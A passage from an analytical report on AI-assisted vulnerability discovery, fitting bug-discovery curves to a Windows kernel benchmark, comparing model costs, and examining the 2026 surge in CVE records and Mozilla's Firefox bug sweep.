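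Two counts are enough to fit a Goel-Okumoto curve, which assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. On that curve, the yield falls by the same proportion with each additional million tokens. If c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of bugs found in the first and second million, the forecast for the third is

c₃ = c₂²/c₁.

Adding up the yields of all future millions gives the ceiling,

a = c₁²/(c₁ − c₂).

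Grok found 18 bugs in the first million tokens and 6 in the second. The fitted ceiling on total bugs is 18²/12 = 27, and the forecast for the third million is 2; Grok found 1. Sol found 51 and then 22, which gives a ceiling of about 90 and a forecast of 9 or 10. Sol found 43 in the third million, bringing its total to 116, well above the ceiling.

| Model | First million | Second million | Goel-Okumoto ceiling | Goel-Okumoto forecast for third | Musa-Okumoto forecast for third | Found in third |
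|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 90 | 9.5 | 14.2 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 27 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 33 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 2 |

The forecast for Sol is still too low when the model allows some bugs to be harder to find than others. The Musa-Okumoto curve, which allows for this, predicts only 14 finds. No mixture of easy and hard bugs makes the expected yield rise, so any such model fitted to Sol's first two counts would forecast at most 22.

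The success with Grok is weak evidence for the Goel-Okumoto model, because the counts are so small that any result from zero to about six would have fit the forecast.

The early counts did not rank the models correctly. Between the first and second million tokens, the yield fell by 67 percent for Grok, 57 percent for Sol and 30 percent for DeepSeek. Sol therefore seemed to be running out of bugs to find almost as fast as Grok, and DeepSeek the slowest. But Sol went on to find 43 bugs and DeepSeek 2. A safety test of Sol that stopped at two million tokens would have missed more than a third of the bugs Sol found.

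Falling precision gave some warning for Grok. All 18 of its reports in the first million tokens were new bugs, but only six of 12 were in the second million and one of 12 in the third. DeepSeek's precision, however, was still 88 percent in its second million, just before its yield collapsed.

### Why Sol's curve may have turned upward

Chance probably doesn't explain all of Sol's recovery. If its discovery rate had been constant over the last two million tokens and each find had been independent, a split at least as uneven as 22 and 43 would occur a little over 1 percent of the time. However, uneven splits are more common when bugs are found in bursts, and Sol stands out partly because it had the most surprising result of seven models.

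Kim and colleagues ran the main comparison only once per model, but they repeated Sol's campaigns with a limit of two million tokens. Over three runs with the disassembler Ghidra, including the original, Sol averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. The slowdown therefore seems repeatable. The additional runs stopped before the third million, so it is unknown whether the recovery is repeatable too.

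Sol slowed down less with other disassemblers than with Ghidra. With IDA Pro, it averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 39 in the second. With Binary Ninja, it averaged 41 and then 46, so a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to those averages has no ceiling, even though the model and the code were the same. Sol had found slightly fewer bugs with Binary Ninja than with Ghidra after one million tokens, but 24 percent more after two million. That lead is uncertain, since two of the twelve targets account for about two-thirds of it.

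One possible reason for the upward bend is that a campaign is a single long run in which the model can build on earlier work, so its discoveries are not independent. Once the model has identified how a driver reads its input, or found a missing check, it can use that information to search the surrounding code. Ozment saw similar dependence among the OpenBSD discoveries.

The distribution of the bugs fits this explanation. Three drivers that read disk images, for the NTFS and ReFS file systems and Storage Spaces, contained 186 of the 248 finds (75 percent), including 99 of Sol's 116. Progress on one of these drivers could have produced most of Sol's last 43 bugs. The published breakdown by target gives counts only for the full budget, so it can't confirm this.

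Pooling the twelve targets does not explain the upward bend, because the sum of several flattening curves also flattens. But pooling does make the total depend heavily on the three disk-image drivers. Sol found 60 more bugs than Opus in those three, while each model found 17 across the other nine. A company with a different mix of software might see no difference between the two models.

### How many bugs the models missed

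Microsoft's later updates provide a partial list of the vulnerabilities the models could have found. Kim and colleagues identified 228 vulnerabilities in the December 2025 build that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The fixes for only 58 of these blocked crashes that the seven models had found, so the models together missed at least 170 vulnerabilities.

The models also found bugs that Microsoft had not fixed. Their crash programs still worked on the September build for 70 distinct bugs. Both searches covered the same build, which capture-recapture requires. Treating the models' output as 58 + 70 = 128 distinct bugs gives a total of

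228 × 128/58 ≈ 500.

Microsoft or the models had found 298 of these, which leaves about 200 that neither had found.

This is a rough estimate. Bugs that are easy for everyone to find make the total too low, as in any capture-recapture estimate. But Microsoft may leave known minor crashes unfixed, which would make the overlap too small and the total too high. The September updates had stopped 54 of the 64 crashes in the two most serious classes, compared with 20 of the 70 in the least serious class.

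Microsoft's fixes and the models' finds were also concentrated in different code. The three disk-image drivers accounted for 40 percent of Microsoft's fixes but 75 percent of the models' finds. In the part of the kernel that draws windows, Microsoft fixed 48 vulnerabilities and the seven models together found only six bugs. Grok's curve therefore flattened because Grok was nearing the limit of what it could find, not because the code was running out of bugs.

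More runs of Sol, the strongest model, would probably find new bugs. Across the main comparison and the additional Sol runs, the researchers identified 146 distinct bugs that still crashed the September build. At least 58 of these each appeared in only one of Sol's eleven runs. By the Good-Turing formula, a twelfth run should find at least 58/11, or about five, new bugs of this kind. The additional runs cost about $2,750 each, so each new bug should cost no more than about $520. These estimates are rough because the eleven runs used five different sets of tools.

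### Runs, crashes and distinct bugs

Kim and colleagues break each model's total into three factors. R is the number of experiments that the model ran on its virtual machine, C is the number of times the kernel crashed, and U is the number of unique bugs reported. Then

U = R × (C/R) × (U/C).

This equation is always true, because R and C cancel. It is useful for showing where two models with different totals diverged.

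| Model | Experiments | Kernel crashes | Crashes per 100 experiments | Unique bugs per 100 crashes | Unique bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13,283 | 431 | 3.2 | 27 | 116 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 1,400 | 55 | 4.0 | 45 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | about 12,600 | 76 | 0.6 | 17 | 13 |

Grok ran few experiments, but they were more productive than Sol's. It spent 65 percent of its tool calls on reading code and only 7 percent on the virtual machine and debugger. GLM ran almost as many experiments as Sol but caused less than a fifth as many crashes. Kimi caused more than twice as many crashes as Grok, but these led to only 12 unique bugs per 100 crashes. Many of Kimi's reports failed because the judge could not build the crash program within the time limit.

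More compute would affect the three factors differently. It would directly increase the number of experiments, which might have helped Grok if its success rate had held up. Doubling GLM's experiments at the same success rate would have added only 13 bugs. GLM had more to gain from choosing better experiments.

Reading more of the code did not predict finding more bugs. Across the 84 campaigns, the rank correlation with bugs found was −0.04 for functions inspected and 0.29 for experiments run. However, the campaigns covered twelve very different targets. The main kernel file has 34,984 functions and yielded 14 finds, while the Storage Spaces driver has 2,346 and yielded 72. Reading more functions might still help within a single target.

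The 154 functions that contained the 248 finds provide better evidence. The models inspected on average between 9 and 27 percent of a target's functions, but between 47 and 89 percent of those 154. GLM inspected 113 of them and reported bugs in 13. All six other models inspected one faulty function within their first 58,000 tokens and reported nothing, while GLM found the bug there after about 600,000.

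In DeepBinary, the models usually reached the right function but failed to recognize or trigger the flaw. This qualifies the earlier point that choosing where to look can matter more than recognizing a bug. But the 154 functions include only those where at least one model succeeded, and functions with undiscovered bugs may also be harder to pick out.

Removing Ghidra's disassembly tools cut the number of bugs Sol found over two million tokens by 67 percent, and removing function and variable names cut it by 37 percent. A fitted curve therefore describes a model together with its tools.

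### Tokens, turns and dollars as measures of effort

DeepBinary measures effort in output tokens, the text a model writes, but models read much more than they write. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) found that input tokens outnumbered output tokens by 84 to 1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 143 to 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 188 to 1 for Haiku 4.5. Two models with equal output can therefore use very different amounts of computing. In DeepBinary, the total cost per million output tokens was about $120 with Sol, $272 with Opus 5 and $6 with DeepSeek.

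Sheng and colleagues gave their three models 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. Each model could read the source code and submit inputs to a test program, with a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes per challenge. Any distinct crash counted, whether or not it came from the bug the challenge was built around.

| Model | Challenges with a crash | Total cost | Cost per challenge with a crash |
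|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | $193 | $3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | $253 | $5.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | $43 | $1.24 |

As in DeepBinary, a cheap model had the lowest average cost but missed many bugs. Opus cost an average of $1.10 per challenge on those that every model crashed and $4.54 on the 13 that no model crashed. Those 13 accounted for about 31 percent of its total cost.

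Although the prompt told it to search as thoroughly as possible, Opus often stopped early. It used a median of 51 turns, compared with 100 for each of the other two models. The fact that it stopped therefore doesn't show that more searching would have been useless. DeepBinary avoids this problem by making each model continue until it has used up its tokens.

FuzzingBrain-Bench is less suited to counting bugs. Sheng and colleagues identify a crash by its type and up to three function names, so they can count one bug several times. They also assigned difficulty levels based on how the same three models performed, so the rise in cost with difficulty is partly circular.

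Zhao, whose cost-saving tool came up earlier, examined how four existing agents use tokens across 200 runs on ten tasks. The runs used 776.6 million tokens in total. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with different software around it. Without any cost-saving method, OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58, Cybench on five for $49.34, and EnIGMA on five for $21.06.

This does not mean that using more compute reduces success, because an agent that fails may keep working until its time runs out, so hard or badly handled tasks use more compute. To measure the effect of additional compute, researchers need to check the same search at several budgets, as Kim and colleagues did.

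Finding and understanding code took 43.1 percent of the tokens in Zhao's study, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17.3 percent. But reasoning problems accounted for more of the blame in the 67 failed runs, at 40.3 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for problems with finding or understanding code. DeepBinary's results are consistent with this, since its models often read the faulty function without reporting the bug.

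More computation may help less when a model does not have to search. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge whether a given piece of code was vulnerable, and found that it did not need longer reasoning or several parallel attempts. A DeepBinary campaign, by contrast, also involves choosing targets, running experiments and building on the results.

### Bugs that do not crash anything

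Every DeepBinary finding had to crash the kernel, which made the reports easy to check. But many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. A program might, for example, keep running normally while giving a user access to someone else's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such flaws logic bugs and defines them as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work.

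Anthropic tested four ways of finding logic bugs with its Claude models, using 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. In code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In an informal proof, it tries to show that the code obeys a rule, and a failed step points to a possible bug. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would send a program down each path. The fourth method was fuzzing with checks that the model wrote.

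*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that when the model knew which rule the code broke, proofs found all 21 bugs, code review 20, symbolic execution 13 and fuzzing one. Without the rule, code review found the most bugs, 11, and proofs found 8. Knowing what the code was supposed to do thus more than doubled the number of bugs that proofs found, and a larger token budget may not supply that knowledge.

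A search that counts only crashes can reach saturation while many logic bugs remain. Anthropic's searches found new logic bugs in widely used software. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Code review found a flaw in macOS that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

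The yield has risen quickly with newer models. Antipov reports that, without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this increase may come from memory, because newer models are more likely to have seen the fixes in training. The searches also found 316 bugs outside the test set, so the models were not only recalling the 21 answers. However, developers had already fixed or known about 189 of the 316, and the models could have remembered some of those too.

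When a suspected bug doesn't cause a crash, someone has to decide whether the behavior is wrong. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, is not an expert in the programming language Rust, so he asked developers who knew it to check a suspected compiler bug before reporting it. Faisal writes that more candidates are still waiting for such checks. A curve of confirmed logic bugs could therefore level off because reviewers are busy, even while the model keeps finding more.

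## The surge in public vulnerability records and its forecasts

DeepBinary and the curl scans each cover a small amount of code. The catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) covers most widely used software, so a general rise in discovery should appear there. Forecasters also use this catalogue. But a discovery curve needs a measure of search effort, and the catalogue has only dates, which show when vulnerabilities were published rather than when they were found.

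### What a CVE record counts

A CVE record gives one publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, a description and usually a severity score. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the records. An issuer is typically the vendor of the affected product or an outside security organization, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data explorer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. GitHub, which hosts open-source code, issues records for many of the projects there, and the company VulnCheck covers flaws that no other issuer has claimed.

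Public vulnerability records lag behind discoveries. Anthropic said on May 22 that its Mythos model had helped identify more than 10,000 bugs of high or critical severity. From March to May, all issuers published about 8,700 records with those ratings, regardless of who found the flaws. Many of the Mythos bugs therefore had no record yet, and some may never get one.

The lag can also grow. One open-source maintainer wrote on Hacker News that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. While the delay grows, records understate a rise in discoveries. If discoveries then peak, records will keep climbing until the issuers clear their backlog.

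Counts also jump when issuers change their practices. Linux became an issuer in February 2024 and began assigning records to thousands of fixes that its developers had copied into older versions of the kernel. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found a similar effect at GitHub, which published 4,313 records in the first four months of 2026, compared with 785 a year earlier. GitHub had expanded its staff and was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had none. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837 over the same period. Together the two issuers published about 4,300 more records than a year earlier, almost exactly the net growth of the whole catalogue.

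Even a single company's monthly total depends on which vulnerabilities are counted. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports that Microsoft's June update included 571 vulnerabilities, of which only 208 were Microsoft's own.

### The rise after April

*SoK* counts 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Changes in record-keeping could explain most of the growth until April, but the growth after that was too broad for this explanation. Records increased in every class of vulnerability and from about two-thirds of the largest issuers, although six of those issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) supplied two-thirds of the increase.

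Epoch AI's counts differ from these by about 1 percent and run to the end of November. The last column leaves out records without a score.

| Month of 2026 | Records | Records per day | Share rated Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 138 | 50% |
| February | 4,417 | 158 | 45% |
| March | 5,923 | 191 | 51% |
| April | 5,649 | 188 | 47% |
| May | 6,824 | 220 | 53% |
| June | 7,815 | 261 | 55% |
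| July | 9,756 | 315 | 58% |
| August | 12,252 | 395 | 61% |
| September | 14,922 | 497 | 57% |
| October | 17,001 | 548 | 53% |
| November | 17,223 | 574 | 51% |

Growth slowed in the autumn. The daily rate rose by 26 percent in September, 10 percent in October and 5 percent in November. The number of records rated Critical or High fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, its first fall since April, but November also had more records still waiting for a score. If the unscored records turn out to be as severe as the scored ones, the fall shrinks to about 2 percent. It is too early to call this a peak, because a limit on how fast issuers can process reports could cause the same slowdown.

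Epoch AI also tracked 21 large vendors and open-source projects separately, leaving out VulnCheck and GitHub's records for other people's code, which removes most of the effect of bookkeeping. These 21 published about 1,500 severe records in June, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. That was more than 3.5 times their highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. Across all issuers, the June total was only 1.4 times the earlier monthly high. So the first large jump came from organizations that mostly report flaws in their own products, some of which had early access to the new models. Epoch AI notes that greater interest in finding bugs may also have contributed.

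*SoK* found the same pattern over the longer period. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after rising at most 1.3-fold in any earlier year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programs, rose 1.6-fold in 2026.

### Severity and credit

The share of records rated Critical or High, meaning a score of at least 7 out of 10, rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent between July and October 2026. A change in the mix of issuers doesn't explain the rise. With the mix held as it was in 2025, the share was 38 percent in 2023, 42 percent in 2024, 46 percent in 2025 and 57 percent from July to October 2026. The share had been growing by four points a year, so perhaps seven of the last eleven points need another explanation. Part of the increase seems to have disappeared by November, according to Epoch AI's monthly figures.

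The issuer usually assigns a flaw's score, which describes how much harm the flaw could do. Tenable, a security company, reports that since April the US standards institute NIST has limited its own analysis to flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in federal or critical software. *SoK* gives priority to the issuer's score, so this change should have had little effect on its figures.

*SoK* counts 268 records that name an AI system as the finder in 2025 and 2,290 between January and October 2026, but these made up only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of all records in each quarter of 2026. That is a lower bound on the share AI found, because most records name no tool and 57 percent name no finder.

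The share of records crediting AI barely changed, which is hard to explain if AI finds account for the surge. If AI had found every record above the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month, its finds would have risen from 19 percent of records in the first quarter to 68 percent in the third, and the credited share should have more than tripled. Either finders became much less likely to mention AI as its use spread, or a good part of the increase had other causes. The severity of the credited records doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it was about the same as for other records from the same issuers.

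The number of people searching rose. Records from January to October 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People with no previous credit received 70 percent of the credits, up from 51 percent in 2025. Credited records grew 2.1-fold while finders grew 2.6-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. The number of finders is the catalogue's closest measure of effort, but it is a poor one because a newcomer with an AI model may search more code in a week than an expert once did in a year.

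### Forecasts from past counts

In February, FIRST (2026), an association of emergency response teams from more than 800 organizations, forecast a median of 59,427 records for the year, with a 90 percent interval of 30,012 to 117,673. The upper limit is 1.98 times the median, and the median is 1.98 times the lower limit. The model therefore seems to work in ratios, so that a count of twice the median is about as likely as a count of half the median.

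By December 5 the catalogue had 109,348 records for 2026. At November's daily rate, the total will pass FIRST's upper limit around December 20. FIRST had said that 70,000 to 100,000 was realistic, and had designed the model more to describe the range of outcomes than to predict a single number, so the forecast came closer than its median suggests. But FIRST's upper limit was almost four times its lower limit, so the range is of little use for deciding how many people to hire.

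FIRST's yearly forecast for 2025 had been off by only 7.5 percent. But every month that year had between 3,000 and 5,500 records, so the forecast's accuracy was no evidence that the method could handle a change in the monthly rate. FIRST's median forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were 51,018 and 53,289 records, both lower than its median for 2026.

In June, FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 vulnerability records. The calculation is in Gamblin's May 5 update, which gives a figure of 65,632. Gamblin calls this a 50 percent increase, but he compares it with monthly forecasts that total 43,757. The increase over FIRST's published median is 10 percent. The actual count passed 65,632 in September.

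Gamblin used exponential smoothing on the daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026. The method keeps a running level ℓ and updates it with each day's count y:

ℓ_t = αy_t + (1 − α)ℓ_(t−1).

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older data lose weight in the model. Some versions of the method add a trend and a weekly or yearly pattern. The level is a weighted average of past counts, which were about 190 records a day in March and April. The forecasts were therefore nearly flat, at 5,326 records for May and 5,784 for October. The actual counts were 6,824 and 17,001.

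No choice of α would have made the October forecast accurate, because the data barely reflected the cause of the rise. Anthropic had announced Mythos three weeks before the series ended, and April's count was lower than March's. From the four months of data he had, Gamblin reasonably judged that the catalogue was expanding its coverage and wrote that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". He also warned that the forecast assumed no change in how issuers worked, and he expected AI-assisted searches to matter more in the second half of the year. Many searchers were already moving to a new discovery curve, but the model extended the old one because it had no input for that expectation.

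Extrapolating the surge also gives a poor forecast. From May to September, the number of records published per day grew by about 23 percent a month. If that growth had continued for two more months, issuers would have published 22,400 records in November, 30 percent more than they did.

### A peak followed by halving

*SoK* includes a different kind of projection, a scenario in which the surge peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. The only part based on current data is the growth in records that credit an AI system, which was 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95 percent interval 5.3 to 14.8). Six more months of growth within that interval would multiply the monthly count by 2.3 to 3.8, so even the measured part leaves the height of the peak uncertain. These records also make up less than 3 percent of all records, and their number depends on who chooses to mention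 AI.

The scenario sets its peak in the period when practitioners expect the surge to end, based on a post by Heather Adkins of Google, a post by Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and a report on the 2026 Linux maintainers' summit. Adkins calls the graph in her post conceptual, so its curve illustrates an idea about the future and is not fitted to data. Clinton wrote in October that things would get much worse before they got better.

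Other Linux developers have given their own estimates. In an August talk, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, compared AI models to fuzzers and code analyzers, which also produced a flood of bugs at first. He expected about 18 busy months (Samuel, 2026, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*), which would last until early 2028. By November, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, thought the worst of the patch flood might already be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). These are informed opinions from people who see the reports arrive, but they concern one project and are not based on a discovery curve.

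*SoK* bases its rate of decline on the history of audits and fuzzing. It cites Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study, Ding and Le Goues on OSS-Fuzz, and Böhme and Falk, but doesn't derive its half-life range of 10 to 24 months from them. The OpenBSD record points to a slower decline. Finds in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of that study to 28 in the second, which gives a half-life of about 43 months if the decline was exponential. Finds in OSS-Fuzz projects dropped much faster, then held steady as new code brought new bugs. Böhme and Falk measured finds against the number of machines, so converting their results to a half-life in months requires an assumption about how fast that number grows.

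The choice matters because a constant half-life implies a finite stock. If R₀ is the monthly rate at the peak and h is the half-life in months, the number of records still to come is

R₀h/ln 2, or about 1.44R₀h.

November's count was about 13,000 above the 2025 average. If that excess were the peak and then halved every 10 months, about 190,000 more surge records would follow, or about 450,000 if it halved every 24 months. For comparison, issuers have published 304,000 records of all kinds since 2018.

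Under steady effort, a surge that follows the Goel-Okumoto model halves at regular intervals. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so a surge that halved in its first 10 months would need another 20 months to halve again, then 40. After five years, it would still be at a seventh of its peak, compared with a sixty-fourth if it had kept halving every 10 months.

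Effort is unlikely to stay steady, and *SoK*'s own projection of costs shows why. It has the cost of a finding eventually falling 4.7-fold a year, a rate taken from Epoch AI's figures for the price of a given level of AI performance. If searchers keep spending the same amount, their effort then grows 4.7-fold a year. Put exponentially growing effort into the logarithmic formula and, once effort is large, the yearly number of finds becomes

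(ln 4.7)/θ ≈ 1.55/θ,

which is constant. Cheaper searching exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and the surge levels off without declining. If harder bugs are more numerous than the logarithm implies, finds keep rising. They fall by half at regular intervals only if the supply within reach of the tools is running out, or if people lose interest.

### Sparse or plentiful

The disagreement about the supply of vulnerabilities is older than AI scanning. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) asked whether the US government should fix the flaws it discovers or keep them for spying. He argued that if vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix takes a usable flaw away from attackers, including foreign governments that already know about it. If vulnerabilities are plentiful, two countries will mostly find different ones, so fixing those found by one country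 hardly affects what the other can exploit.

In a speech that year, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are "dense or sparse", according to a copy on the Dailydave mailing list. In a passage that OODA Loop quotes, he said that removing one vulnerability from six is an improvement of about 15 percent, but removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value". Geer also wanted the US government to buy vulnerabilities and have them all fixed, which makes sense only if the supply is limited.

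Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, which weakens the simple arithmetic. His example was Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. When difficulty varies, the number of flaws left matters less than how easily an attacker would find them. If a program has ten bugs that each turn up once in 100 trials, ten that turn up once in 10,000 and ten that turn up once in a million, fixing the easiest ten removes only a third of the bugs but cuts the number an attacker can expect to find in the next trial by 99 percent. A different ten bugs would be easiest for an attacker using another method, though, so that attacker might lose much less.

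Whether the 2026 surge should end by itself depends on the same question. *SoK* cites Adkins and the maintainers' summit for the view that it will, once people have searched the existing code. Duplicate reports give this view some support because, in capture-recapture, heavy overlap between searches implies a small pool of bugs. Kroah-Hartman said that kernel developers frequently receive very similar reports at almost the same time. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that the kernel's rules now send AI-found bugs through the public process, because people find the same ones so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

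Results from a group led by Yan Shoshitaishvili at Arizona State University suggest that better methods can enlarge the pool of flaws that similar models can reach. According to WeLiveSecurity, the group first found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel using earlier GPT models. Organizing the models' work in a way similar to Mythos raised the number to about 600, and training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. Mythos itself had reportedly found 479. The account omits budgets and false positive rates, and the group was finding flaws faster than it could report them, so the totals are less certain than counts of confirmed fixes. Still, a threefold increase on one code base is evidence against the idea that a single sweep will clear the existing stock.

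Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, uses a popular name for the surge in his title, *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. He considers the number of undiscovered flaws in a program highly uncertain and warns against assuming that the past discovery rate will continue. His main argument is that, whatever the number, teams that fix flaws one at a time during a surge either fall behind or have no time for anything else, and new code brings back the same mistakes. He would rather remove the conditions that allow a whole class of flaw.

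His example is an old web application in which every database query was vulnerable. His team wrote one safe function for running queries, moved every query to it and added an automatic check that rejected code running queries any other way. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from returning. In Faghani's equation, fixing vulnerabilities one by one only reduces the stock U, while a change like this also lowers η, the rate at which developers add to it.

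Few large programs are as uniform as that application, and Gaynor accepts that this remedy won't work for some flaws, but he considers it suitable for six of the ten leading causes of vulnerabilities exploited in 2025. Android is a larger test. Its developers moved much of their new code to languages that prevent memory errors, and *SoK* reports that these errors fell from 76 percent of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. Even when a program has many individual flaws, they can thus be manageable for developers who can remove a whole class at once.

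A peak in CVE records would not settle the dispute between the two camps. Records could fall because few flaws remain, because the current models have found nearly all the flaws they can, or because maintainers can't confirm any more reports.

### What the age of the bugs can show

The age of newly found flaws seems more promising, because a limited supply of old flaws should eventually run out. *SoK* measured a flaw's age from the release that introduced it to its fix. Between July and October 2026, the monthly rate of Critical or High flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

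These figures are good evidence that earlier searches missed many severe flaws in widely used code, and that searchers can now find them. They are weaker evidence that searchers are finding old flaws disproportionately. Most of the increase came from growth in records of every age, and the share of old flaws among dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the kernel, *SoK* could date only 2 to 3 percent of records, and these may not be typical, because software with well-documented releases may attract more searching than other software.

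*SoK* reports no sign of exhaustion in the code it could date, but none would be expected yet unless the stock of undiscovered flaws had been very small. Suppose that finders were removing 2 percent of the old severe flaws each year in 2025 and became ten times faster in mid-2026. They would then remove about 18 percent a year, and monthly finds would drop by only 6 or 7 percent over four months, far too little to notice while the number of searchers was still growing. If finders had already been removing 30 percent a year, the same speed-up would halve the stock in a little over two months. A decline that steep could show up even in these records, so the data are evidence against a nearly empty stock, but they can't distinguish a stock that will last five years from one that will last fifty.

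## Firefox and the delay between finding and fixing

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and allows time for a fix, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. Public records therefore tend to appear after the fix, and the number published depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws as well as how fast people find them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published unusually full accounts of both.

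### The Firefox sweep

Mozilla began searching Firefox with Anthropic's models in February 2026. According to the *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), published on Attack & Defense, the blog of Firefox's application security team, the initial search found more than a dozen confirmed security issues, each with a test case that reproduced it. Mozilla's engineers then found dozens more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that the work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos led to 271 in Firefox 150, released in April.

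Part of the increase came from better software around the models. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a pipeline built on Mozilla's existing fuzzing system. Many virtual machines run in parallel, and on each one a model searches a single file and has to write a test that triggers any bug it suspects. Other parts of the pipeline remove duplicates and track each bug until a fix ships. Mozilla had the pipeline running before it got access to Mythos, so it could replace one model with another. It has not published the tokens or dollars spent, so nobody can plot the 271 bugs against effort.

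Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives the monthly totals from Mozilla's chart. Firefox releases fixed 258 security bugs in all of 2025, or 21.5 a month. The count was 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla's breakdown of the April total is as follows, with the three middle figures estimated from its statement that they were roughly equal:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April |
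|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Same pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

The last two rows add up to 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025, so fixes would have risen sharply even without the pipeline. Some of the outsiders were probably using AI too.

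Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to bugs that cause certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether an attack would work. The 180 high-rated bugs are serious, but an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage.

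More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Citing foreign media, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that fixing vulnerabilities took 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Even if the share was already that high in April, effort had risen less than threefold while fixes had risen about twentyfold. Either each fix needed much less work than before, perhaps because the reports came with working tests, or much of the earlier 10 percent went to other tasks.

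Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox several times by the same general route, so Mozilla changed the design to close that route entirely. Mozilla later found in its logs that the models had tried the route many times without success. This supports Gaynor's argument for removing whole classes of flaw, since one change stopped attempts that would otherwise have produced more bugs to fix.

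### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

In its April announcement, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Drawing on its long experience with researchers' reports, it argued that Mythos could find every category of flaw that humans could. It also said that Mythos had found no flaw beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. But a tool that can find flaws of every category may still miss individual flaws, and about two weeks later Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

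Later releases should show whether finds are falling, but the published counts use different units:

| Release or date | Published count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| All April releases | 423 | Bugs |
| Firefox 153, July 21 | 63 | Advisory entries, three of them covering groups of bugs |
| Firefox 154, August 18 | 58 | Advisory entries, four of them covering groups of bugs |
| Late September | 76 | Vulnerabilities |
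| Firefox 159, late October | 167 | Security fixes |

The July and August figures come from Mozilla's (2026) advisories for each release. The September count comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), and the October count comes from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

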